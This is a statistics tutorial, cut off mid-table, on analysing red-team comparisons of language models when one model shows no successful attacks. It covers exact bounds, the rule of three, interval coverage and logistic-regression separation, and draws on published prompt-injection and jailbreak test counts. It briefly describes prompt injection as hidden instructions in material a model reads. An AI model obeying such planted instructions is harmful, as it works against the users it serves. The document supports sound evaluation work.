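# Comparing two red-team results when one model shows no successful attacks: tests, estimates and bounds for small samples

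## The comparison and the three questions it raises

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Testers of a language model try to draw out behaviour that its developer wants to prevent. A judge, either a person or another model, decides whether each attempt succeeded, and the attack success rate is the share that did. Testers once used red teaming mainly to learn which kinds of attack work. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers now increasingly use it to support claims that one system is safer than another, or that a safety measure worked.

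Such a comparison has two arms, here a baseline model and a safety-trained model. Sometimes the attacks break the baseline model several times but never break the safety-trained model, which is then called the zero arm. This result is welcome but awkward to analyze, because several standard formulas fail when an arm has no successes, and they can do so while still producing output that looks normal.

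The smallest useful case of the problem has 20 attempts per model. The figures are an invention, and no laboratory measured them.

| | Attack succeeded | Attack failed | Attempts | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | 4 | 16 | 20 | 20% |
| Safety-trained model | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0% |
| Both together | 4 | 36 | 40 | 10% |

The calculations that follow assume that the attempts are independent, the judge makes no mistakes, and the attacks resemble the ones that matter in real use.

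### True rates and observed shares

Four of these 40 attempts succeeded, all against one model, and describing that result takes no statistics. But people almost always run red-team tests to learn how the models would fare against further attacks of the same kind, which requires inference. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a medical example. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years and 40% of patients on the old one do, the survival rates in the trial differ, but "the new treatment is better" is a claim about patients outside the trial.

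The observed share of successful attempts is an estimate of the true rate, the probability that an attempt of a given kind succeeds. The true rate cannot be observed directly, and it has no meaning until the kind of attempt is specified. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore define it relative to a distribution of harmful requests, a criterion of success, and the conditions under which the attacker works. Two true rates are worth comparing only if all three match. If they do not, a larger sample will not help, just as it would not help a doctor who compared three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

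The binomial model connects the true rate to the count. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with the same probability p, the probability of exactly k successes is

P(k) = C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n attempts succeed. For k = 0 the formula shrinks to (1 − p)^n, the probability of failing n times in a row. Applied to the two results in the example, it gives these values:

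| If the true rate were | Chance of 4 successes in 20 | Chance of 0 successes in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | 82% |
| 5% | 1.3% | 36% |
| 10% | 9.0% | 12% |
| 20% | 22% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 13% | 0.08% |

Each column holds the result fixed and varies the true rate, so its numbers are the likelihood, which measures how well each candidate rate accounts for the result. The rate with the highest likelihood is the maximum likelihood estimate. For the baseline model, this estimate is 20%, the same as the observed share, and the likelihood falls on either side of it. For the safety-trained model, the likelihood keeps rising as the rate falls to zero, the lowest possible value, so the estimate is zero. However, a true rate of 5% would also produce no successful attacks more than a third of the time.

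### P-values, intervals and coverage

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if some hypothesis is true. Suppose the hypothesis is that the safety-trained model has a true rate of 20%. No count is lower than zero, so the one-sided p-value is the chance of zero successes in 20 attempts, 0.8^20, or about 1.2%. An analyst using the common 5% threshold would reject the hypothesis. The p-value is not the probability that the hypothesis is true, and a large p-value does not show that two models are equally safe, because the test may have been too small to detect a difference.

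This calculation also treats the baseline's 20% as known, although it is an estimate from 20 attempts. If both models had a true rate of 10%, neither result would be very surprising on its own, as the table of probabilities shows. A test of the difference between the models has to allow for chance in both results at once.

A confidence interval gives a range of values rather than a yes-or-no result. The "95%" in its name describes the procedure, which should produce intervals that contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The percentage a procedure actually achieves is called its coverage, and it can be well below 95% when samples are small.

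*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formulas for tests of language models. For yes-or-no outcomes, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the observed share s) is √(s(1 − s)/n), where n is the number of attempts, and the 95% interval is s ± 1.96 standard errors. Miller derives the interval from the central limit theorem, which requires a large number of test items. For the baseline model, the standard error is 8.9 percentage points and the interval runs from about 2.5% to 37.5%. For the safety-trained model, s is zero, so the standard error is also zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Taken literally, this interval would mean that 20 attempts had established the model's attack success rate with complete certainty.

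If the true success rate is 5%, 36% of samples of 20 attempts will contain no successful attack. In those samples the interval shrinks to the single point zero and misses the true rate, so the nominal 95% interval's actual coverage is about 64%.

The standard error's collapse to zero also affects comparisons. For two independently tested models, Miller combines the standard errors as √(SE_A² + SE_B²). In the example, the safety-trained model had no successful attacks, so it adds nothing to that sum. The interval for the drop in attack success rate, from 2.5 to 37.5 percentage points, therefore reflects only the uncertainty in the baseline model's rate, as if the safety-trained model's rate were known perfectly.

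### Odds and the logistic model

Analysts often work with odds instead of rates. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. In the example, the baseline model's observed odds are 4 to 16, or 0.25. In this report, the odds ratio is always the safety-trained model's odds divided by the baseline's. A value of 1 means no difference, and a value below 1 means the safety-trained model is harder to break.

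The usual tool for yes-or-no outcomes, logistic regression, models the logarithm of the odds. With two arms it takes the form

logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b·x,

where x is 0 for the baseline model and 1 for the safety-trained one. Setting x to 0 shows that a is the baseline's log odds. Moving x from 0 to 1 adds b, so b is the difference between the two log odds, which is the logarithm of the odds ratio. For two arms alone the model merely restates the table. Its appeal is that an analyst can add further terms, for the language of the attack, say, or the category of harm.

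If one attack had succeeded against the safety-trained model, the odds of success would be 1 to 19, or 0.053, and the odds ratio would be 0.21. The regression would then give a = −1.39 and b = −1.56. With no successes, the odds and the observed odds ratio are both 0. The logarithm of 0 is not a finite number, so the regression has no finite estimate of b.

### Three questions in one zero

People who look at 4 of 20 against 0 of 20 may want to know quite different things:

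- How high could the safety-trained model's true rate be?
- Do the two models differ at all?
- How large is the difference?

A single calculation, such as a p-value, cannot answer all three questions, because they draw on different parts of the data. Suppose 18 of 20 attacks had succeeded against the baseline model, and still none of 20 against the safety-trained model. If the two models were equally vulnerable and the 18 successes had landed at random among the 40 attempts, the chance of all 18 landing on the baseline would be about one in 600 million. The difference between the models would be beyond reasonable doubt. But we would know no more about the safety-trained model than before, because its record would still be 0 of 20, and a true attack success rate of 10% would produce that record 12% of the time. The tiny p-value would therefore offer little reassurance to someone deciding whether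 to deploy the model for millions of conversations.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose attacks succeed once in 2,000 attempts on the baseline and never in 2,000 attempts on the safety-trained model. The safety-trained model's attack success rate is then known fairly precisely, since a true rate of even 0.5% would almost never produce 2,000 straight failures. But there is no evidence of a difference between the models, because if they were equally vulnerable, a single success would be equally likely on either.

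The size of the difference is also uncertain, and more so as a ratio than in percentage points. If the baseline's true rate is 20% and the safety-trained model's is 10%, training halved the risk. If the safety-trained model's rate is instead 0.1%, training cut the risk by a factor of 200. Twenty failed attacks in a row are more likely at the lower rate (a 98% chance against 12%), but they do not rule out the higher one. The drop is 10 percentage points in the first case and 19.9 in the second, about twice as large, while the reduction factors differ a hundredfold. An analyst can therefore be fairly confident that training helped and still have almost no idea by what factor.

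In the invented example, it is unclear even whether the two models differ. Standard tests comparing 4 of 20 with 0 of 20 give p-values on both sides of the 5% threshold.

### Zeros in published system cards

Developers publish results like this. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issues a system card with test results for each major release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September, includes a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that the model reads during a task. The test used 110 browser environments, with ten attempts in each. Without additional safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded, across 10 environments. With a set of safeguards called auto mode, none did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July, includes an earlier version of the test with 129 environments. The counts here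 are for models with extended thinking on.

| Test | Model | Environments with a successful attack, no safeguards | Environments with a successful attack, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| July | Claude Mythos 5 | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
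| September | Claude Fable 5 | 18 of 110 | 1 of 110 |

The two arms in each row are the same model with and without safeguards, so the comparison measures the effect of the safeguards, not of safety training. Even the unprotected arm involves more than one model. In the September test, some sessions switched to an older Claude model when a classifier for cyber or biology content fired, and 21 of Fable 5.1's 29 successful attacks came through such a switch.

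The three questions have different answers for Fable 5.1, much as they do in the invented cases. If auto mode had no effect, the ten environments with a successful attack would all fall on the unprotected side less than one time in a thousand, so the evidence for a difference is strong. The protected rate is less certain. If the environments were drawn at random from a wider population in which 2% were breakable with auto mode on, a test of 110 would still show no successful attacks about 11% of the time. The reduction from roughly 9% could therefore be less than fivefold, or it could be very large. In the July rows, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 have identical results with auto mode on, with no successful attacks, so the evidence about their protected rates is the same even though Mythos 5 was far more vulnerable without auto mode.

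Under auto mode, Fable 5 had one successful attack in 1,100 attempts and Fable 5.1 had none. This difference is not enough to conclude that the newer model is safer in that mode.

Comparisons that isolate safety training and report all their numbers are harder to find. In a test of simulated influence campaigns, Anthropic ran a "helpful-only" variant of Claude Mythos 5.1, one with reduced harmlessness training, eight times per scenario at each of three difficulty levels. At the highest level, its median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32. Anthropic reports that fully trained versions refused to engage with the tasks, but not how many times it tried them. The coding tests do include a count. Against a strong automated attacker, none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Every success came through the older model that takes over when a classifier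 fires. But the classifier did not assign requests to the two models at random, so the two sets of requests may differ in difficulty.

Anthropic gives no interval for any of these zeros, though it warns in the table captions that the highlighting of the best scores ignores the margin of error. It does give margins elsewhere, such as 91% ± 4% for Opus 5 on a set of election-related conversations, and in the September card it calls the difference between two and five successful attacks in 2,800 attempts indistinguishable from noise. Readers may well conclude more from a zero without an interval than the data support. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, rests on the 0 of 129. If one such environment in a hundred were breakable, a set of 129 would still contain no breakable ones about 27% of the time.

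## How high the true rate could be when no attack succeeded

When 0 of 20 attacks succeed, the textbook interval runs from 0% to 0%. The bootstrap, which analysts often use when they distrust that interval, gives the same result. It draws many new samples from the data with replacement and uses the spread of their results to measure uncertainty. Because every attempt in the data failed, every new sample consists of 20 failures, and even 10,000 samples would all have an attack success rate of zero.

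The same thing happens with real data. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, computed both intervals for language models on a mathematics competition with 15 questions, and for some models both shrank to a point. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem.)

### The exact bound and the rule of three

A bound that works at zero starts from candidate true rates instead of the observed share. The chance of n failures in a row, (1 − p)^n, shrinks as the true rate p grows. Setting this chance equal to a small tolerance α and solving for p gives the highest rate that the result does not rule out:

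(1 − p)^n = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n).

With no successes in 20 attempts and a tolerance of 5%, the upper bound on the true rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. A model with a higher true rate would show no successful attacks in 20 attempts less than 5% of the time. The 95% confidence level describes the procedure, not the chance that the true rate is below 13.9%.

Taking logarithms of the equation gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln α. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is −2.996, so the bound at α = 0.05 is roughly 3/n, which is easy to calculate mentally. This is the rule of three, usually credited to a 1983 paper for doctors by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who read about complication rates of zero or have not yet had a serious complication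 themselves. In smaller samples the rule is rougher, but it is conservative because it overestimates the bound. For 20 attempts it gives 15%, where the exact bound is 13.9%. For 100 attempts it gives 3%, where the exact bound is 2.95%.

The rule also applies to published results with no successful attacks. Anthropic found no successful attack on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser environments with auto mode on, so attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of such environments.

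Comparing one model's upper bound with another's observed rate is misleading. If one of 20 attacks succeeds against the first model and none of 20 succeeds against the second, the first has an observed rate of 5% and the second has a rule-of-three bound of 15%. Comparing these numbers would make the unbroken model look three times as risky. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against such comparisons and notes that combining several bounds compounds their pessimism. Suppose testers try 20 attacks in each of ten harm categories and all 200 fail. Each category has a bound of 13.9%, but if all ten true rates were that high, the chance of 200 straight failures would be about one in ten trillion. Together, the 200 attempts give a bound of 1.5% on the average rate across the categories.

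### One-sided or two-sided

Statistical software often gives a higher limit for the same data. The usual exact interval for a proportion, the Clopper–Pearson interval, allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With no successes, its lower limit is zero and its upper limit solves (1 − p)^n = 0.025. For 0 successes in 20 attempts, the upper limit is 16.8%.

However, no true rate can be lower than zero, so the 2.5% set aside for the lower end goes unused. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero*, part of the manual for the statistics program Prism, explains that an interval with a nominal confidence of 95% therefore gives 97.5%.

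The one-sided bound of 13.9% is appropriate if the analyst planned only to ask how high the rate could be. If the analyst would have reported a two-sided interval for any other count, the upper limit should stay at 16.8%. Switching to 13.9% after seeing no successes breaks the 95% guarantee, though not by much. At a true rate of 14%, an analyst who switches this way would miss the true rate in 6.4% of tests. In 4.9% of tests there are no successes and the bound falls below 14%, and in 1.5% there are seven or more and the whole interval lies above 14%.

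### Wilson and Bayesian limits

The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but repairs the standard error, which it computes at each candidate rate instead of at the observed share. A rate p belongs to the interval if the observed share s lies within 1.96 of those standard errors:

|s − p| ≤ 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

When s is zero, squaring both sides and dividing by p gives p ≤ 1.96²/(n + 1.96²). For 20 attempts, this upper bound is 3.84/23.84, or 16.1%.

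A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, a distribution that describes which true rates are plausible before the test. The test results then update the prior to a posterior. Unlike a confidence interval, a range taken from the posterior has a stated probability of containing the true rate, provided one accepts the prior. The simplest choice is the uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After n failed attempts and no successes, the posterior probability that the rate exceeds u is (1 − u)^(n + 1). The resulting upper bound equals the exact bound after one more failed attempt. For n = 20, the 95% point of the posterior is 13.3% and the 97.5% point is 16.1%.

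The Jeffreys prior, another common default, has a density proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which rises to infinity as p approaches 0% or 100%. It places 6.4% of its weight on rates below 1%, compared with 1% for the uniform prior. This hardly matters when there are plenty of successes and failures, but when there are no successes, the lowest rates also fit the data best, so the extra weight on them lowers the limit to 11.7%.

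The last column of this table gives the chance of seeing no successful attacks in 20 attempts if the true rate equals the two-sided limit. The rule of three has no two-sided version, so its entry is calculated with a true rate of 15%.

| Method | One-sided 95% bound | Upper limit of two-sided 95% interval | Chance of 0 of 20 at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook, bootstrap | 0% | 0% | 100% |
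| Exact | 13.9% | 16.8% | 2.5% |
| Rule of three | 15.0% | – | 3.9% |
| Wilson | 11.9% | 16.1% | 3.0% |
| Uniform prior | 13.3% | 16.1% | 3.0% |
| Jeffreys prior | 9.0% | 11.7% | 8.4% |

By this standard, the Jeffreys limits are too low for a safety claim. The one-sided Jeffreys bound of 9.0% is even worse, since a model with that true rate would show no successful attacks in 20 attempts 15% of the time. The one-sided Wilson bound of 11.9% has the same weakness to a lesser degree, since a model with that true rate would show none about 8% of the time. For a one-sided claim when no attack succeeded, the exact bound avoids this problem and is just as easy to compute.

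Statisticians have argued about which prior to use when no events are observed. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2008) compared the candidates in *A Comparison of Bayes-Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors*. In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (2009), the same three statisticians supported the uniform prior among noninformative priors. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects to all noninformative priors because different ones can lead to conflicting advice. It recommends a prior built from existing knowledge and warns that deliberately cautious bounds can backfire when used in a later decision.

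For language models, Bowyer and colleagues instead use uniform priors so that the result depends on the benchmark alone, and they argue that reliable prior knowledge is usually missing. Uniform priors seem the better default for a published safety result, because a developer's prior about its own model would persuade few outsiders. A developer making an internal decision has more reason to use its prior knowledge.

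### Which intervals hold up in simulations

To compare the intervals for a single model, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They computed five kinds of interval at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how often each contained the true rate.

The textbook and bootstrap intervals contained the true rate too rarely, especially in small samples. Even with 100 questions, the 95% textbook interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior had close to their nominal coverage at all sample sizes, while the Clopper–Pearson interval was wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

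That advice needs care in red teaming. When true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only about 1 in 101 samples of size 100 contains no successes, so the averages mostly describe other situations. The experiment also favours the Bayesian interval because it draws the simulated rates from the interval's prior, which mathematically guarantees that a 95% interval has an average coverage of exactly 95%. Bowyer and colleagues did check other cases. When true rates were centred near 17%, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, but the problem faded quickly with more data.

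For 20 attempts and low true rates, the binomial formula gives the coverage of each 95% interval directly:

| True rate | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Uniform prior, equal tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 98% | 98% | 0% |
| 1% | 18% | 98% | 98% | 82% |
| 5% | 64% | 92% | 98% | 92% |
| 10% | 88% | 96% | 99% | 96% |

The zero in the last column arises because a Bayesian interval is usually cut by removing 2.5% of the posterior at each end. After 0 of 20, that leaves a range from 0.12% to 16.1%, which excludes models with a true rate below 0.12%, including one that no attack can break. The code that Bowyer and colleagues print for a single model cuts the interval this way. Starting the interval at zero and ending it at the posterior's 95% point, 13.3%, avoids the problem. The Wilson interval's shortfalls in this table are less worrying because they all come from samples with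 several successes, where the interval makes the model look more vulnerable than it is.

A newer comparison, in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026), gives more weight to low rates. The paper presents evalstats, a Python package that selects a statistical method to suit the data. To choose its defaults, Arawjo simulated pass-or-fail tests with 12 fixed success rates between 2% and 98%, using 2,000 repetitions for the single-sample intervals. At a true rate of 2%, about 74% of samples of 15 contain no successes, so zeros are common in this design. Arawjo also judged each method by its worst coverage as well as its average, a stricter standard that suits safety work.

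For a single pass-or-fail rate with 15 to 100 items, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval, in agreement with Bowyer and colleagues. Bootstrap intervals were overconfident in almost every case, and Arawjo strongly advises against them below 100 items. Below 15 items, the package reports no statistics at all. The exact bound is still valid there, but it is loose. Ten attempts with no successes are consistent with a true rate as high as 26%.

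### How many clean attempts a bound requires

The equation for the bound also works in reverse. An analyst who wants to claim that the true rate is below p needs at least

n = ln α / ln(1 − p)

attempts, all of them failures. With 95% confidence, a bound of 10% takes 29 clean attempts, a bound of 5% takes 59, and a bound of 1% takes 299. A bound of 0.1% takes 2,995. Each tenfold reduction in the bound costs about ten times as many attempts.

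These are minimum numbers, and a test planned around them can easily fail to support a 1% bound even when the true rate is lower. If the true rate is 0.5%, 299 attempts would produce no successes only 22% of the time. Even at a true rate of 0.1%, about a quarter of such tests would record at least one success. Testers who expect an occasional success can plan for 473 attempts, which also support a bound of 1% if no more than one succeeds.

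Testers have to decide whether to allow one success before they start. Suppose they run 299 attempts, see one success and then continue to 473 in the hope of meeting the standard that allows one. A model with a true rate of exactly 1% would pass at one stage or the other 7.6% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

### Are public benchmarks large enough?

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this arithmetic to eight public test suites. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, and so has a possible commercial interest in how developers test their models. The central calculation is nonetheless easy to check, since it is the chance of a clean result, (1 − p)^n. This table gives some of the results and adds a column for 20 attempts:

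| True rate | 20 attempts | 250 | 520 | 2,100 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A clean run on it, meaning one with no successful attacks, gives a one-sided bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174. For the largest suite in the audit, which has 2,100 items, the bound is 0.14%. Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed for a 1% bound, and none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. For a harm that matters even at one success in 10,000 attempts, a clean run on any of these suites gives almost no information, because a model with that rate would usually have a clean run too.

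Kaur also measures how far a clean run should shift someone's beliefs. The method is to compare a given harm rate with half that rate, dividing the chance of a clean run at the lower rate by its chance at the higher one. If the choice is between 1% and 0.5%, 138 clean prompts double the odds in favour of the lower rate, and 458 multiply them by ten. Twenty clean attempts multiply them by only 1.1. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run on all 520 AdvBench prompts multiplies the odds by 1.3.

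Bounding one model's rate also takes far fewer prompts than comparing two models' rates. Kaur estimates that a test needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%. A test using AdvBench would detect such a drop less than a quarter of the time.

The audit measures little about the suites besides their size. Kaur assumed the harm rates instead of measuring them, and the suites do not all test the same thing. For example, the audit includes XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, which test whether a model refuses too much. The formula treats prompts as independent, but many suites contain groups of near-identical requests, so the real bounds are probably higher than the calculated ones.

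For the rarest harms, Kaur concludes that developers should stop enlarging benchmarks and look for other evidence, such as the result of a stronger attack. In an invented example, a full attack campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. That is about as much as 4,400 prompts with no successful attack would do if the true rate were either 0.1% or 0.05%. To use that figure, testers must know how often the campaign breaks an unsafe model. They can measure this on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, but according to Kaur almost no laboratory reports the result.

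## Why the logistic regression breaks and its Wald test misleads

An upper bound describes only the safety-trained model. To compare that model with the baseline, most analysts fit a logistic regression. If 4 of 20 attacks succeed against the baseline and 0 of 20 against the safety-trained model, the regression coefficient b (the log odds ratio) has no finite estimate, but software usually prints one anyway, with a p-value close to 1.

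### A likelihood with no peak

For the invented example, the log-likelihood of the model logit(p) = a + b·x is

ℓ(a, b) = 4a − 20·log(1 + e^a) − 20·log(1 + e^(a + b)).

The first two terms come from the baseline and the last from the safety-trained model, so b appears only in the last. That term is negative for every finite b and rises toward zero as b falls, so lowering b improves the fit for any value of a. As b goes to minus infinity, the last term vanishes, the best value of a is the baseline's log odds of −1.39, and the log-likelihood approaches 4·log 0.2 + 16·log 0.8, or −10.008, which no finite b reaches.

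The maximum likelihood estimate of b is therefore minus infinity, which means an odds ratio of zero. This describes the 40 attempts correctly, since the fitted rates of 20% and 0% equal the observed rates. The problem arises when a program reports a finite estimate instead and computes a standard error from it.

### Complete separation, quasi-complete separation and overlap

In 1984 the statisticians Albert and Anderson classified the data patterns that decide whether the estimates are finite. Each attempt i has a vector of predictors x_i, which here is (1, 0) for the baseline and (1, 1) for the safety-trained model. The classification, which Kosmidis and Firth (2020), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, restate, depends on whether some vector γ can sort successes from failures:

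- Complete separation: some γ makes γ·x_i positive for every success and negative for every failure.
- Quasi-complete separation: no γ does that, but some nonzero γ makes γ·x_i at least zero for every success and at most zero for every failure.
- Overlap: no nonzero γ meets even the weaker condition.

γ defines a flat boundary through the space of predictors. Under complete separation, all successes lie strictly on one side and all failures strictly on the other, while quasi-complete separation allows some points to lie on the boundary. Albert and Anderson proved that at least one estimate is infinite if and only if the data show either kind of separation.

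In the example, the baseline's successes require the first component of γ to be at least zero and its failures require it to be at most zero, so it must be zero. The safety-trained model has only failures, so the second component can be any negative number. The vector (0, −1) therefore meets the weaker condition, with all 20 baseline attempts on the boundary, and the data are quasi-completely separated. The likelihood keeps rising in the direction of this vector, as b falls and a stays fixed. If one attack had succeeded against the safety-trained model, the second component would also have to be zero, and the data would overlap.

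Complete separation would require all 20 attacks to succeed on the baseline and none on the safety-trained model, and then a would be infinite as well. According to *Regression Action Set*, part of the documentation for the statistics program SAS, the log-likelihood approaches zero (a perfect fit) under complete separation and some other constant under quasi-complete separation. Here that constant is −10.008.

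Separation is more common in small samples. In 10,000 simulated datasets with no true effect, *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024), a paper on dose-finding trials, found complete separation 18% of the time with 49 patients, 3.4% with 98 and never with 490. Larger samples help less in red teaming, because the true success rates can be so low. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would still show no successful attacks in 37% of tests with 1,000 attempts.

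Zeros also become more common when testers split their results by attack method. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports success rates for seven methods on three models, with 50 attempts for each pair. With a fine-tuned classifier as the judge, 7 of the 21 rates were zero. One method, PAP, which rewords harmful requests as persuasive appeals, succeeded nine times on Vicuna and never on Llama 2. A regression that gave each combination of method and model its own coefficient would have several infinite estimates.

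### Why the Wald p-value approaches 1

The Wald test divides the estimate of b by its standard error and compares the ratio with a normal distribution. The standard error comes from the information, which measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves at the estimate. An arm with n attempts and a fitted rate p contributes information n·p(1 − p), and with two arms

SE(b)² = 1/(n₀·p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1/(n₁·p₁(1 − p₁)),

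where the subscript 0 marks the baseline and 1 the safety-trained model. The baseline's share is 1/3.2, or 0.31, and stays there. In the zero arm, p₁ is roughly e^a·e^(−|b|) when b is far below zero, so its information is about n₁·e^a·e^(−|b|), or 5·e^(−|b|) in the example. The standard error then grows like e^(|b|/2)/√5. The estimate in the numerator grows only in proportion to |b|, so the ratio shrinks to zero and the p-value rises to 1.

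This table holds a at −1.39 and shows what a program would compute if it stopped at various values of b:

| b | Fitted rate, safety-trained model | Log-likelihood below its limit by | Standard error | Wald ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 in 31 | 0.67 | 1.4 | −1.45 | 0.15 |
| −5 | 1 in 595 | 0.034 | 5.5 | −0.91 | 0.36 |
| −10 | 1 in 88,000 | 0.0002 | 66 | −0.15 | 0.88 |
| −15 | 1 in 13 million | 0.000002 | 809 | −0.02 | 0.99 |
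| −20 | 1 in 1.9 billion | 0.00000001 | 9,850 | −0.002 | 0.998 |

The ratio is furthest from zero near b = −2.4, where it is −1.48 and the p-value is 0.14, the smallest p-value that any stopping point could give.

The point at which a program stops depends on its settings. Once b is well below zero, each step of the usual fitting algorithm lowers b by about 1 and improves the log-likelihood by less than the step before. When the improvement falls below a threshold, the program reports convergence. *Mean and median bias reduction* (Kosmidis, 2022) explains that the output shows finite numbers because the stopping criteria are met at finite values, even though the true estimates are infinite.

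In the example, the coefficient from glm(), the standard function for logistic regression in the statistics language R, depends on how the 40 attempts are entered. With one row per attempt, the default stopping rule ends the fit at a coefficient of about −19.2, with a standard error near 4,000 and a p-value of 0.996. With one row of counts per model, the same rule is stricter in effect, and the fit ends at about −24.4, with a standard error near 53,000. Read literally, the first coefficient means that safety training cut the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 200 million, and the second by a factor of 40 billion.

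The Wald p-value is just as uninformative. If the baseline had 18 successes instead of 4, the evidence for a difference would be overwhelming, but the one-row-per-attempt fit would give a p-value of 0.995. The likelihood ratio test still works because it uses the log-likelihood, which is almost exactly right wherever the program stops iterating.

### The Hauck–Donner effect

The Wald test begins to fail before the estimate becomes infinite. *Wald's Test as Applied to Hypotheses in Logit Analysis* (Hauck and Donner, 1977) showed that the test statistic can fall towards zero as the estimate moves away from the value being tested. For a large enough true effect, the test's chance of detecting it drops to the significance level, so a test at the 5% level would detect the effect only 5% of the time.

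Their illustration had two arms of 100 observations each, with 25 successes in one arm. Yee (2020), in *On the Hauck-Donner Effect in Wald Tests*, varied the number of successes in the other arm and found that the effect sets in at about 92 successes at the high end and two at the low end. The low end is the one that matters for red teaming:

| Successes in the second arm | b | Standard error | Wald ratio | p-value |
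|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 100 | −1.85 | 0.51 | −3.59 | 0.0003 |
| 3 of 100 | −2.38 | 0.63 | −3.77 | 0.0002 |
| 2 of 100 | −2.79 | 0.75 | −3.72 | 0.0002 |
| 1 of 100 | −3.50 | 1.03 | −3.39 | 0.0007 |
| 0 of 100 | −∞ | no finite value | close to 0 in software | close to 1 in software |

When the number of successful attacks on the second model falls from 3 to 1, the model looks safer, but the Wald test gives weaker evidence that it is. This happens because the usual standard error of a log odds ratio is the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of the table's four counts. As the smallest count falls from 3 to 1, its reciprocal rises from 0.33 to 1 and dominates the sum. If the count is zero, the formula divides by zero.

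With 100 attempts per arm, the Wald test is only slightly distorted until one arm has no successes. In the smaller invented example, 4 successes against 1 gives a Wald p-value of 0.18, which is weak evidence of a difference, but a reasonable result. With 4 against 0, the p-value rises to 0.996.

Yee proves that in a two-by-two table the effect can occur only when the log odds ratio is above 2 or below −2. In a safety comparison, that means an odds ratio below about 0.14, a large reduction of the kind developers hope for. Adding attempts to both arms does not remove the effect if the observed rates stay the same, because the point at which the Wald statistic starts to shrink depends on the rates and the ratio of the two sample sizes. Adding attempts only to the low-rate arm does help. Yee's test for the effect, available in the R package VGAM, checks whether the Wald statistic would shrink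 if the estimate moved further from zero.

### Symptoms in the output

*Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (Rusch, Sablica and Hornik, 2026) shows this problem in survey data on trips to Lake Somerville in Texas. The regression predicts whether a person visited the lake from the cost of the trip, the cost of visiting another lake, and whether the person paid Lake Somerville's annual user fee. Everyone who paid the fee visited, so the estimated coefficient for the fee is positive infinity. R printed 15.98, with a standard error of 602.91 and a p-value of 0.98. This output implied that fee payers had almost nine million times the odds of visiting, yet that the fee had no detectable effect. The likelihood-based confidence interval had a lower limit of −25.6, and its upper limit was missing.

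The signs that should make an analyst suspicious are:

- a coefficient far larger than the others, often beyond 10 in either direction
- a standard error many times larger than the coefficient
- a Wald p-value near 1 for a predictor that plainly matters in the raw counts
- fitted probabilities of almost exactly 0 or 1
- an unusually high number of iterations, or a convergence warning
- a missing or enormous confidence limit

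None of these is dependable. R's glm() printed no warning for any of the following three fits:

| Data | Pattern | Coefficient | Standard error | Wald p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Somerville trips | every fee payer visited | 15.98 | 602.91 | 0.98 |
| Philadelphia 76ers, 2014 | no wins in 17 games | −19.24 | 844.97 | 0.98 |
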